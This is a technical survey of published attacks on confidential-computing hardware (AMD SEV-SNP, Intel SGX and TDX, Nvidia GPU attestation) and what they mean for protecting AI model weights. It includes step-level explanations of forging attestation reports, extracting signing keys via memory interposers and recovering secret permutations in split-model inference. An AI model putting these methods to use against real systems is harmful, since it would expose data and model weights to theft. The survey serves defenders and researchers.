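Foreshadow, which university researchers published in August 2018, broke Intel's SGX by a method related to Meltdown. An operating system can mark any page as absent from memory, and a program that reads an absent page gets an error. Before raising that error, the affected processors passed on whatever the core's innermost cache held for that address, without the check that protects enclaves. The researchers used this to read the key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign attestation reports. With that key, an attacker could sign a valid report for an enclave that did not exist. Intel changed the microcode and replaced the attestation keys.

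CacheWarp (2023) attacked AMD's SEV-SNP and altered data instead of reading it. A processor keeps recent writes in its cache and copies them to main memory later. An old instruction empties the cache without copying anything, and a malicious hypervisor could run it at a chosen moment to leave the virtual machine using an outdated value. Suppose a login program sets a variable to 0, changes it to 1 if the password is wrong, and treats 0 as success. If the hypervisor discards the change, any password works. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers could use this method to break into encrypted virtual machines and gain administrator rights inside them. AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update.

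A successor called StackWarp followed in January 2026. One of its discoverers advised operators to install AMD's updates and, for sensitive virtual machines, to turn off hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. The advice is sensible, but it relies on the operators, whom SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out.

### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

SEV-SNP depends on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The table sits in ordinary main memory, and AMD's secure processor has to fill it in when the server starts. Three attacks from 2026 get around SEV-SNP's protections, and two of them interfere with this step.

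Modern server processors consist of several small chips in one package. On AMD's processors, a network called Infinity Fabric carries data between them. It uses one set of rules for main memory addresses and another for the addresses of devices, such as network cards. The secure processor sets the memory rules and locks them before the main cores start. The main-board firmware sets the device rules, because the board's maker knows which devices are attached, and then sends the secure processor a request to lock those too.

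Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found two faults in this arrangement. The secure processor never checked that anyone had locked the device rules, so altered firmware could skip the request and leave them open to the hypervisor. And when the secure processor itself accessed main memory, the fabric consulted the device rules first. (For requests from the main cores it did not, which is why nobody could simply redirect those.)

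The hypervisor could therefore add a device rule that covered the table's addresses but routed them to no real destination. When the secure processor wrote the table's starting entries, the fabric discarded them, and start-up finished without an error. The table in memory still held whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand, including in the entries that should have stopped the hypervisor from writing to the table.

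The researchers used this in two ways. One was to turn on SEV-SNP's debugging mode, in which the secure processor decrypts a virtual machine's memory at the hypervisor's request. A bit in a page of settings controls this mode, and the attestation report shows the bit, so a customer can refuse a machine that starts in debugging mode. With control of the table, the hypervisor could change the bit after the customer had checked it. The page is encrypted, so the attacker cannot choose what to write, but a random change to the encrypted data sets the bit half the time. Over 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average, close to the two expected by chance, and took 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed attempts.

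The same page holds the virtual machine's measurement. The researchers started a harmless virtual machine, copied its encrypted measurement, and pasted it into the page of a malicious one. Every time they tried this, the secure processor signed a report describing the harmless software. A key broker that relied on such a report would send the model's decryption key to the attacker.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the main-board firmware but no physical access. AMD treats both as untrusted in its threat model, so SEV-SNP is meant to resist this attack. The team tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They had no suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4 chips, and they did not want to risk ruining a rented cloud machine by altering its firmware.

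Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on April 14, dates the fixes for server chips between November 26 and December 15, 2025. Its summary mentions only Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes also includes Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' ability to read a virtual machine's memory at will.

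AMD also gives the minimum firmware version that customers should accept in an attestation report. Fabricked can forge the measurement in a report but not the firmware version, because the signing key depends on the version. Customers who enforce the minimum are protected from this attack, even if the operator is unwilling to install the update.

### Mior: the graphics card that answers for memory

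Researchers at ETH Zurich made Mior public in November 2026. It attacks the same step and works on firmware that already contains the fix for Fabricked. *Mior* (2026) describes how the team sent the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controlled instead of to main memory. The team uses the name Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA) for attacks that misuse the network inside the chip.

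The device was a graphics card, which has its own memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe that the secure processor reads its table entries back to check them. Lost writes would fail such a check, but the graphics card can store the entries and return them. Start-up then succeeds while part of the real table remains unset, including the entry that protects the table itself.

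From there, the attack resembles Fabricked. The team turned on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, then read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one and obtained a false attestation report. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, a newer option that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of protected memory.

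The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, and needs a suitable device connected over PCIe. AI servers meet the last condition because they contain many graphics processors. The team again used an EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but could not test them.

AMD lists new secure processor firmware dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers have to get it from their server's maker, so many were still waiting for the complete update when the researchers published the attack and its source code.

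### Skyfall: registers left in the cache

Skyfall, disclosed in the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. It reads data that the processor fails to clear, without tampering with the page-ownership table.

A core's innermost cache can store the data for an address in any of several slots. To save time, AMD's processors predict the slot from a short hash of the address and check the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so if an attacker reads one of his own addresses whose hash matches that of a secret's address, the processor may briefly compute with the secret before it detects the mistake. The timing of later instructions can then reveal the secret. AMD disclosed a group of flaws of this kind, the Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025.

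At the time, the researchers knew only of hashes of ordinary program addresses. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also hashes physical addresses and addresses internal to the chip, so an attacker can reach data that no program has an address for. Gaps in AMD's earlier fixes made this possible.

When a virtual machine pauses, the processor saves the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a core is working on. The processor loads them again the next time the hypervisor starts the virtual machine. The hypervisor can deliberately make this start fail. By the time it fails, the processor has already brought part of the saved state into the cache, and it does not clean up as it would after a normal run, so the hypervisor can read what is left.

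The researchers recovered saved registers and a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. To get the key, they altered the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real victim would not make this change, but they say that an attacker could instead use SEV-Step, an existing tool that lets a hypervisor run a virtual machine one instruction at a time. The result matters to developers who keep model weights on such a disk.

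| | Fabricked | Mior | Skyfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Hypervisor and main-board firmware | Hypervisor, main-board firmware and a PCIe device | Hypervisor |
| Tested on | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | AMD EPYC server processors |
| Can read protected data | All of the virtual machine's memory | All of the virtual machine's memory | Saved registers, including a disk key |
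| Can alter data or forge reports | Both | Both | Neither shown |
| AMD's fixes for servers | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | Secure-processor firmware August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December | Microcode August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

### Intel's TDX and Nvidia's GPUs

*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP through interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a handler. A hypervisor has to deliver interrupts to its virtual machines, but some handlers change the interrupted program's data, so an interrupt at the right moment can turn a failed login into a successful one. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers bypassed authentication and gained full administrator rights on both makers' platforms. AMD attributed the flaw to the Linux kernel's support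 for SEV-SNP, and Linux's developers disabled the most useful of these interrupts by default for confidential virtual machines.

Intel's TDX is designed to prevent the hypervisor from running a virtual machine one instruction at a time. TDXdown, a 2024 attack, bypassed this protection by slowing the processor's clock, and Intel updated the TDX module. The SparSEEty experiment recovered whole conversations from a TDX virtual machine without breaking its encryption.

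These attacks are narrower than Fabricked, which gives the hypervisor free access to the victim's memory. The difference doesn't show that TDX is more secure. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde considered testing Intel's chips for the same kind of routing flaw but gave up because the mechanism that checks the configuration is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published some of its firmware source code, which the team used to locate the debugging bit in the settings page. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, examined what malicious main-board firmware could do to TDX. It found no weakness, but it also complained about missing specifications and source code. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers with brief physical access can break TDX too.

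An attacker who breaks the CPU's enclave has little reason to attack Nvidia's GPU directly, because he can try to steal the weights while the GPU works as designed. The weights usually pass through the virtual machine's memory in readable form, so an operator with the access Fabricked provides can copy them there. Once the weights have moved to the GPU, he can look for the session key that protects traffic between the two chips, or change the driver so that it copies the weights back from the GPU.

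This makes a strong case for OpenAI's proposal to let only the GPU decrypt the weights, and for accelerators like Ascend-CC that do not rely on the CPU. It also means that even if the GPU's own protections had no known weaknesses, that would be little evidence that the whole server is safe. Researchers who pieced together Nvidia's design did find security weaknesses.

### Learning from memory that stays encrypted

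An attacker who controls the hypervisor but can't read the encrypted data can still learn something from how it changes. AMD's processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and the result depends on the key, the contents and the address. Identical contents therefore produce different encrypted blocks at different addresses, but writing the same contents to the same address twice produces the same encrypted block.

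Suppose a network stores the two-byte outputs of eight neurons in one encrypted block. An attacker who controls the hypervisor sees the encrypted block as A for one input, B for the next, and A again for the third. The attacker can't read the values but can tell that the first and third inputs produced the same eight outputs. In many networks, the block that repeats most often is all zeros, from neurons that did not respond. Which neurons respond depends on both the input and the weights, so a long record of repetitions contains information about both.

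HyperTheft (2024) used changes of this kind to recover a neural network's weights, and the related CipherSteal attack recovered users' inputs. The method requires no equipment, unlike the BarraCUDA experiment, which used probes, but the network must run on the CPU. When a confidential GPU does the calculations, the intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory, where the hypervisor cannot read them even in encrypted form. The danger is therefore smaller for large hosted models, but small models that companies run on ordinary confidential virtual machines are exposed.

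Tying the encryption to the memory address was supposed to prevent attackers from comparing encrypted data at different addresses. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) got around this in *Heracles* by using the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages under SEV-SNP. An attacker who can get a guess encrypted at the address where a secret was once stored can compare the two encrypted blocks to see whether the guess was right.

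Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from making these comparisons, but only on chips that support it and servers where the operator has turned it on. AMD does not try to close every such leak. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, it puts attacks that use the processor's cache and memory-bandwidth controls outside SEV-SNP's threat model. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), it also puts physical interposers outside the threat model, and it plans no fix for them.

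### Keeping only part of a model in an enclave

A company may want to put its model on hardware without confidential GPUs, such as a customer's own server, a car or a phone, where the device's owner is the person most likely to steal the model. Such devices often have a small enclave on the CPU and a fast but unprotected accelerator. Running the whole model in the enclave would be too slow, so designers are tempted to keep the secrets there and run most of the computation on the accelerator.

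Early designs kept only the most sensitive layers in the enclave, which left the other layers for anyone to copy. Newer ones shuffle the weights before delivery, so that they are useless to anyone who does not know the order. The enclave keeps the secret order and rearranges the data to match as it passes through. TransLinkGuard, one such design, works in three steps at the point where the data needs a new order:

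1. The GPU hands a list of intermediate results to the enclave. The enclave adds random noise, shuffles the list and returns it.
2. The GPU multiplies the noisy list by the shuffled weights.
3. The enclave subtracts what the noise contributed to the answer.

Without the noise, the GPU's owner could work out the new order by comparing the list before and after the shuffle. If the noise is completely fresh each time, the owner learns nothing from the comparison.

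Using fresh noise each time requires a lot of computation, however. To subtract the noise's contribution, the enclave has to multiply the noise by the weights, which is the work the GPU was supposed to take over. In Llama 3 8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, the matrix in question has about 59 million weights in each of 32 layers. For every token, the enclave would have to multiply by nearly 2 billion weights, almost a quarter of the model. Designers avoid this by having the enclave store a few noise lists along with their precomputed contributions, and mix the lists in new random proportions each time. The contributions mix in the same proportions, so the enclave can subtract them with little computation.

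*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that mixing noise from a few precomputed lists undermines the protection the noise is meant to provide. Every mixture stays within the patterns those lists can form, and an attacker can learn them.

A toy example with one stored noise list, 2, 5, 1, 3, shows why. The GPU has computed 10, 20, 30, 40, and its owner runs the same input twice:

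| Run | Random multiplier (secret) | After adding noise (secret) | After shuffling (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12, 25, 31, 43 | 31, 12, 43, 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 18, 40, 34, 52 | 34, 18, 52, 40 |

The owner subtracts the visible list of run 1 from that of run 2 and gets 3, 6, 9, 15. The original numbers have cancelled out, so these differences must be a multiple of the shuffled noise. Shuffling does not change a total, so the run 1 list would add up to 100 without noise. It adds up to 111, so its noise adds up to 11, which is a third of the differences' total of 33. Subtracting a third of each difference (1, 2, 3, 5) from the run 1 list leaves 30, 10, 40, 20, so the secret order is third, first, fourth, second. Real systems have more noise lists, and layers with thousands of numbers, so the attacker needs more runs and more algebra.

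Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets from Llama 3 8B in about six minutes and report that the attack scales to a model with 405 billion weights. At six minutes a layer, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours.

The same shortcut undermines designs that check whether the GPU computes correctly. Soter, for instance, hides test inputs among the real data and compares the GPU's results with known ones. It makes each test input by combining ten stored inputs, so the test inputs always stay within the same ten-dimensional space, while real data varies freely between batches. An attacker who collects enough batches can tell the two apart, then return correct results for the tests and tamper with everything else.

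Saini and colleagues assumed an enclave that leaks nothing, so chip makers cannot fix this flaw with a microcode update. Splitting a model could still be secure in principle, but these designs were fast because they reused noise that should have been used only once. Designers can go back to generating fresh noise each time and accept the slowdown, or run the whole model on an accelerator with its own protection.

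### A verified machine and a diverted connection

Even when the enclave and its software are sound, a cloud customer still needs to know that they are connected to the machine the attestation report describes. A valid report shows only that a genuine machine with the right software exists somewhere.

An operator can run a genuine enclave alongside an ordinary server that records everything. The customer's program connects to the ordinary server and sends its random number. The ordinary server passes the number to the enclave, receives a genuine, freshly signed report, and passes it back to the customer's program. Every check on the report succeeds, so the customer sends confidential prompts to the ordinary server, which records them.

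A vulnerability reported in July 2026, CVE-2026-33697, lets an attacker divert a client's connection to another machine even if the client verifies a genuine one. For an AI service that advertises private inference, this is as bad as a broken enclave, because users rely on the check to decide where to send their data.

The usual precaution is to include the enclave's public key in the report, as the key broker in the earlier example required. The ordinary server can then forward the report but can't decrypt what the customer encrypts with that key. This ties the report to a key but not to a particular conversation, so if the matching private key leaks from the enclave, anyone who obtains it can set up a server elsewhere and use the genuine report to pass that server off as the enclave.

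A stricter design ties the report to a single connection. When two machines set up an encrypted connection, both can calculate a value that is unique to it. The enclave includes this value in its report, and the client compares it with its own. If the operator has relayed the report from another connection, the values don't match and the client closes the connection. The check takes almost no computation, but the programs at both ends have to implement it, and a customer can't tell from the word "attested" whether they do.

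### What the patches repair

Defenders of confidential computing can point out that each of AMD's flaws had a specific cause and that AMD responded with updates. Customers can check the attestation report to see whether a server has the update for Fabricked. Other security technology also matured through public research of this kind, and a product that nobody attacks in public is not necessarily safer. An ordinary virtual machine is less secure, because the operator can read the weights without any attack.

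In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the page-ownership table on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips by attacking while the table had to protect itself but was not yet complete. Fabricked followed in April 2026, and Mior in November. The ETH Zurich team found two more attacks on the fabric, BreakFAST and Staleus. XCA explains that in BreakFAST, the attacker redirects the secure processor's traffic to the network that configures the chip's own components. Staleus makes the secure processor bypass the main cores' caches, so that it may work with old data. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a virtual machine's recent changes could be lost in this way.

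XCA argues that these attacks have a common cause. AMD designed its interconnect fabric for servers on which everyone trusted the firmware and the hypervisor, and let both configure it. Confidential computing treats both as hostile, but the secure processor still sends its most important instructions over routes that they can influence. The interconnect's settings are spread over dozens of components, and the team doubts that anyone can test all the combinations or prove them safe. The team calls for the interconnect to be redesigned.

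The team benefits if its discoveries seem important, but Mior is good evidence for its view. After AMD had repaired the missing lock check that allowed Fabricked, Mior, a related attack, still reached the same table by another route. I therefore expect further flaws in the start-up of SEV-SNP on current chips. The case against enclaves in general is weaker, because the argument about the fabric does not apply to a chip that sets up its own protection without help from untrusted firmware. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether Intel's chip does so reliably.

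A laboratory attack shows that a particular chip running particular firmware fails against an attacker with particular powers, some of which are harder to get than others. The researchers chose a main board that accepts altered firmware. Many boards accept only firmware signed by the maker, which would hinder an intruder with a stolen administrator's password from using Fabricked or Mior. This restriction would not hinder a cloud company that designs its own boards, and it does not affect Skyfall. None of the three teams attacked a commercial cloud, and their experiments do not show whether any provider has ever used such a flaw.

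A patched server resists the published attack, but the patch cannot undo an earlier theft. A developer can replace a stolen key after the update, but anyone who stole the model's weights still has a usable copy. AMD's list of fixes for Fabricked includes the EPYC 7003 series, which went on sale in 2021. If those chips were vulnerable from the start, an operator who found the flaw before it was published had more than four years to use it.

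The repair process favours the operator. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, have to learn of a flaw before their customers do because they install the updates. AMD released its first fix for Fabricked in November 2025 and published its bulletin in April 2026. For more than four months, a provider could have compared the old and new firmware to work out what had changed, while its customers had no public warning to insist on the new version.

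## Attacks on enclaves by someone with physical access

A technician who opens a server can reach the wiring between the processor and its memory modules, which a hypervisor cannot do. Server processors encrypt the enclave data that crosses this wiring, and for years tapping it seemed too expensive to be a practical threat. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who built one of the devices described below, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks that need parts costing between $10 and $1,000. The attacks exploit two gaps in how these processors protect memory.

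### The same data gives the same ciphertext

The first gap is that the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same contents to the same address twice gives the same encrypted block, or ciphertext. HyperTheft also exploited this gap.

Suppose a program stores a secret bit at one address and changes it from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The ciphertexts here are invented:

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a counter |
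|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7c41… | 7c41… |
| Second | 1 | e09b… | e09b… |
| Third | 0 | 7c41… | 52fd… |

An observer who sees only the third column can tell that the first and third values are equal. If they also know that the program always starts with 0, they know all three values. In the last column, the processor mixes in a number that goes up with every write, so equal values no longer look equal.

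With a larger set of possible values, the observer can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to contents, provided the program still handles few different values at that address. Model weights are a poor target because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, and such blocks seldom repeat. Programs that use decryption or signing keys are much better targets.

AMD's ciphertext hiding does not protect against a device attached to the memory bus, because it restricts only what the hypervisor can read, and the device reads the bus without going through the processor.

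### Old data passes as new

The second gap is that the processor doesn't check freshness, meaning whether the data it reads is the latest version. If an attacker restores an old ciphertext or stops a new one from reaching memory, the processor decrypts the old data without an error. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

To notice old data, a processor has to count its writes to each 64-byte line of memory. There are far too many lines to fit a counter for each one inside the chip. If the counters are in main memory, an attacker can restore an old counter along with the old line.

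An integrity tree prevents an attacker from restoring old memory contents undetected. *SecScale* (2024) describes the tree that SGX uses in Intel's older PC processors. The lowest level holds a counter for each line of memory. Each higher level holds counters for the groups below it, up to a root inside the processor. Every group also has a tag, a short checksum that only the processor can calculate, and the tag depends on the counter one level up. An attacker who restores an old line must also restore its old counter, then the counter above that, and so on up to the root, which he cannot reach.

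The tree gets taller as memory grows. If each group has eight members, one tebibyte of memory (about 1.1 trillion bytes) needs 12 levels:

```
lines in 1 TiB:    2^40 bytes / 2^6 bytes per line = 2^34 lines
11 levels cover:   8^11 = 2^33 lines   (too few)
12 levels cover:   8^12 = 2^36 lines   (enough)
```

If eight counters and their tag fill one 64-byte line, the lowest level alone takes up 128 gibibytes, an eighth of the memory it protects. Checking the counters for a single read can require up to a dozen more reads, although the processor can reduce that number by caching some of the upper levels.

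A tree was practical for the PC version of SGX because it protected at most 128 megabytes, which takes only seven levels, according to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025). The server version, released in 2021, protects up to 512 gigabytes and has no tree. Intel left the tree out because fetching its levels slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory, as its engineers explained in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), first published by Intel in March 2021. Without the tree, encryption makes each memory access only slightly slower.

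According to the same paper, customers lost some protection against someone with access to the hardware. Server SGX does not guarantee integrity or freshness against such an attacker, and it guarantees confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, not while the data is changing. Intel had therefore disclosed both gaps more than three years before the first of the five attacks.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

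Two of the attacks give a location in memory a second address, called an alias. A processor enforces its access rules by address, so if it blocks the hypervisor from a protected address but not from its alias, the hypervisor can use the alias to read and overwrite the ciphertext.

Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size at start-up. In BadRAM, which researchers disclosed in December 2024, the attacker alters this chip so that it reports too large a size. The processor then assigns addresses to memory that does not exist, and the module maps them to memory already in use. The researchers used this attack to break AMD's SEV-SNP, and SecurityWeek put the cost of the equipment at $10. Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* explains that the attacker could replace the measurement of a virtual machine containing a back door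 with one copied from a legitimate machine, so that the compromised machine passed attestation.

The BadRAM attack doesn't always require physical access to the server. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports that some manufacturers leave the chip on the memory module unlocked so that software can control the module's decorative lights. An attacker with administrator rights on the host can then rewrite the chip's contents remotely.

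AMD issued firmware that checks the memory modules at start-up. Intel already ran such a check for TDX and server SGX. According to *Rogue Memory*, the older SGX would have stopped the attack almost entirely because it protected the integrity and freshness of memory.

A start-up check can find only aliases that exist at start-up. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they could add no hardware to detect aliases within SGX's protected memory while the server was running. Battering RAM, which an overlapping team disclosed on September 30, 2025, exploits this weakness. Its $50 interposer for DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5, behaves normally while the server starts. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker can later flip a switch to make it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

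Battering RAM worked against SEV-SNP and server SGX. Server SGX encrypts all enclaves with the same key and relies on address checks to keep them apart. Intel acknowledged that the attack gave "arbitrary read/write access" to SGX-protected memory.

Intel recommended a stronger mode called cryptographic integrity, which adds a keyed tag to each line of memory. But Intel describes Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon processors and lists this mode only for fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, so owners of the machines the researchers broke cannot use it.

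### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap became public on the same day as Battering RAM. Its interposer only records ciphertext on DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that processes confidential data in SGX enclaves, and received the secret seed that its members share.

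Much of the same team followed with TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. Like the earlier interposer, their new one cost less than $1,000 and observed memory traffic without altering it, but it worked on DDR5. They tested it against SGX, TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP.

Repeated ciphertexts can reveal a signing key because of how digital signatures work. Intel's attestation keys use a common type of signature based on elliptic curves. To sign a message with hash h, the program picks a random number k, derives a public value r from it, and uses the private key d to calculate

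s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

where n is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who finds out k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The program processes k a few bits at a time. It fills a table with one precomputed value for each possible group of bits, then fetches the value for each group in k in turn. The attacker records the ciphertexts as the program fills the table, and later matches the fetched ciphertexts against them.

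In a simplified version with two bits per group, the table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their ciphertexts are A, B, C and D. If the program fetches C, A and D, the attacker knows that k is 10 00 11 in binary, or 35. The real attack needed only one signature to recover Intel's key, but the attacker must also control the operating system in order to pause the enclave and place the right data on the module he is watching.

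Writing code so that its execution doesn't depend on secrets does not prevent this attack, because the contents of memory still repeat. Researchers extracted signing keys from a routine written this way in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in an AMD confidential virtual machine on a chip with ciphertext hiding.

The consequences are worse on Intel's chips. The researchers took the key that a server uses to certify its attestation keys, even though the server had all of Intel's updates. According to the Ritual survey, they then signed a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still received Intel's highest rating. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that this kind of theft is possible because SGX and TDX hold attestation keys in main memory. On AMD's chips, the secure processor signs the reports, and the researchers instead took keys belonging to programs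 in the virtual machine.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can obtain the model key that a developer keeps in a key broker. On an ordinary computer, he writes a report containing the measurements she expects, her random number and his own public key, then signs it with the stolen key. The report passes the broker's check of the CPU, the broker releases the model key, and he can decrypt her weights file once he has a copy of it. He doesn't have to open the server she rents, because he can extract an attestation key from an Intel server he buys himself.

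### A genuine GPU report from another machine

The developer also asks for a report from the GPU, and nobody has extracted a signing key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU in this way. Chuang and colleagues got past this check too, without attacking the GPU. They tested two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model.

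The researchers ran their workload on a machine with no working enclave. When a customer asked for proof of one, the machine sent a forged CPU report and a genuine report from a confidential GPU in a different computer, which it passed off as its own. The GPU report passed every check because a real Nvidia chip, running approved firmware in confidential mode, had signed it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that attackers can run AI workloads this way "without any TEE protections".

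Nvidia's design relies on the CPU to attest to the connection between the CPU and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a verifier checks a GPU. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates, checks with Nvidia whether any has been revoked, and compares the measurements of the firmware and driver. These checks establish that the GPU is genuine, but not which computer it is in. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on many servers, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor".

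Some systems bind the GPU's report to the CPU's. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine collects the GPU's report first and places it inside the CPU's report, which the CPU then signs. After that, nobody can swap in another GPU's report as long as the CPU's signing key is safe. But an attacker who has stolen that key can forge a CPU report, put another GPU's report inside it, and sign it.

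The binding can withstand a stolen CPU key only if it depends on a secret in the GPU. If the developer encrypted the model key so that only one GPU could decrypt it, as OpenAI proposed in 2024, a thief could not use a borrowed report to read the weights on his own machine. The GPU would also have to check the tasks it receives, as Ascend-CC does, or a fake virtual machine could make it decrypt the weights and copy them out. Each Nvidia GPU has its own certified identity, so a simpler precaution is to keep a list of which GPUs belong with which CPUs and refuse any other pair.

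### DDRop

TEE.fail reads data, whereas DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, changes what the processor reads back. Its interposer exploits the error handling on the memory connection to make the memory module discard a write without warning the processor. The parts cost $159, excluding labour and development. Someone can install the device in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software, but the attacker must also control the hypervisor and the main-board firmware.

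The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5. DDR5's command format blocks the aliasing that Battering RAM relied on. DDRop also runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

On TDX, DDRop targets the secure page tables, which control which memory a virtual machine can reach. When the hypervisor supplies a page for a new table, the TDX module fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps ciphertext that the attacker prepared in advance to decrypt to entries of his choice. His own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory, and the method works every time.

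The attacker's next step depends on how the operator configured the processor. TDX's default mode, logical integrity, does not put a keyed tag on each line of memory, so he can overwrite the encrypted settings of another customer's virtual machine. As in the Fabricked attack on AMD's chips, he cannot choose the new contents, but each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning on debugging, which lets the hypervisor copy the victim's memory in readable form. He then restores the original settings, and the victim's attestation shows nothing wrong.

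Cryptographic integrity, the stronger mode, stops both of these steps because the tags depend on each virtual machine's key. It does not stop the attacker from tampering with his own virtual machine, where he has the right key. He starts a virtual machine with a back door, reaches its control data through the altered page table, and replaces its measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module then issues a valid report for the trusted program, which is not running. So the stronger mode protects a virtual machine that is already running, but an attacker can still deceive a customer who is about to send a model key to a new one.

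The researchers say that DDRop also lets an attacker interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks freshness protection too, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. Stale data alone can be a serious problem; the CacheWarp attack, for example, discarded the result of a failed password check.

| Attack | Parts | Method | Demonstrated on | Fix for existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
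| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | Creates aliases at start-up | SEV-SNP | Firmware check at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | Creates aliases while the server runs | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | None for the DDR4 machines |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Server SGX | None |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | None |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Drops writes | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Stronger mode on TDX prevents some results |

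### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail as they had to the earlier interposer attacks, by saying that their threat models exclude such attacks. Both companies had published this exclusion years before the attacks. Intel did not assign Battering RAM or WireTap an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no countermeasures against Battering RAM.

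The researchers reply that the technology is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list as possible attackers rogue technicians and contractors, suppliers who tamper with a server before delivery, and authorities who compel a company to give them access. KU Leuven (2025) also mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with the researchers, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

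The purpose of memory encryption supports the critics. In SGX, as Johnson and colleagues confirm, access checks already keep other software out, so the encryption is there to stop people who can intercept data outside the processor. It is therefore odd for the threat model to exclude people who tap the memory wiring, although the encryption still defeats a thief who removes a memory module and reads it once.

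The makers' answer is good enough for a company that rents from a large, well-guarded provider and mainly fears hackers, fellow tenants and people with stolen administrator passwords. None of these attackers has physical access to the memory modules. The company still needs to ensure its key broker accepts only that provider's machines, because a forged attestation report can come from anywhere.

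This answer is little help to a model developer that distrusts the provider or the state where the data centre is located. The Ritual survey quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025 and thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary. In her view, the technology makes it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. DDRop's parts cost $159, which does not refute her, because parts are a small share of the total cost. A provider would also risk being exposed by a whistleblower and losing its customers, though a state agency that can order secrecy has less to fear from either.

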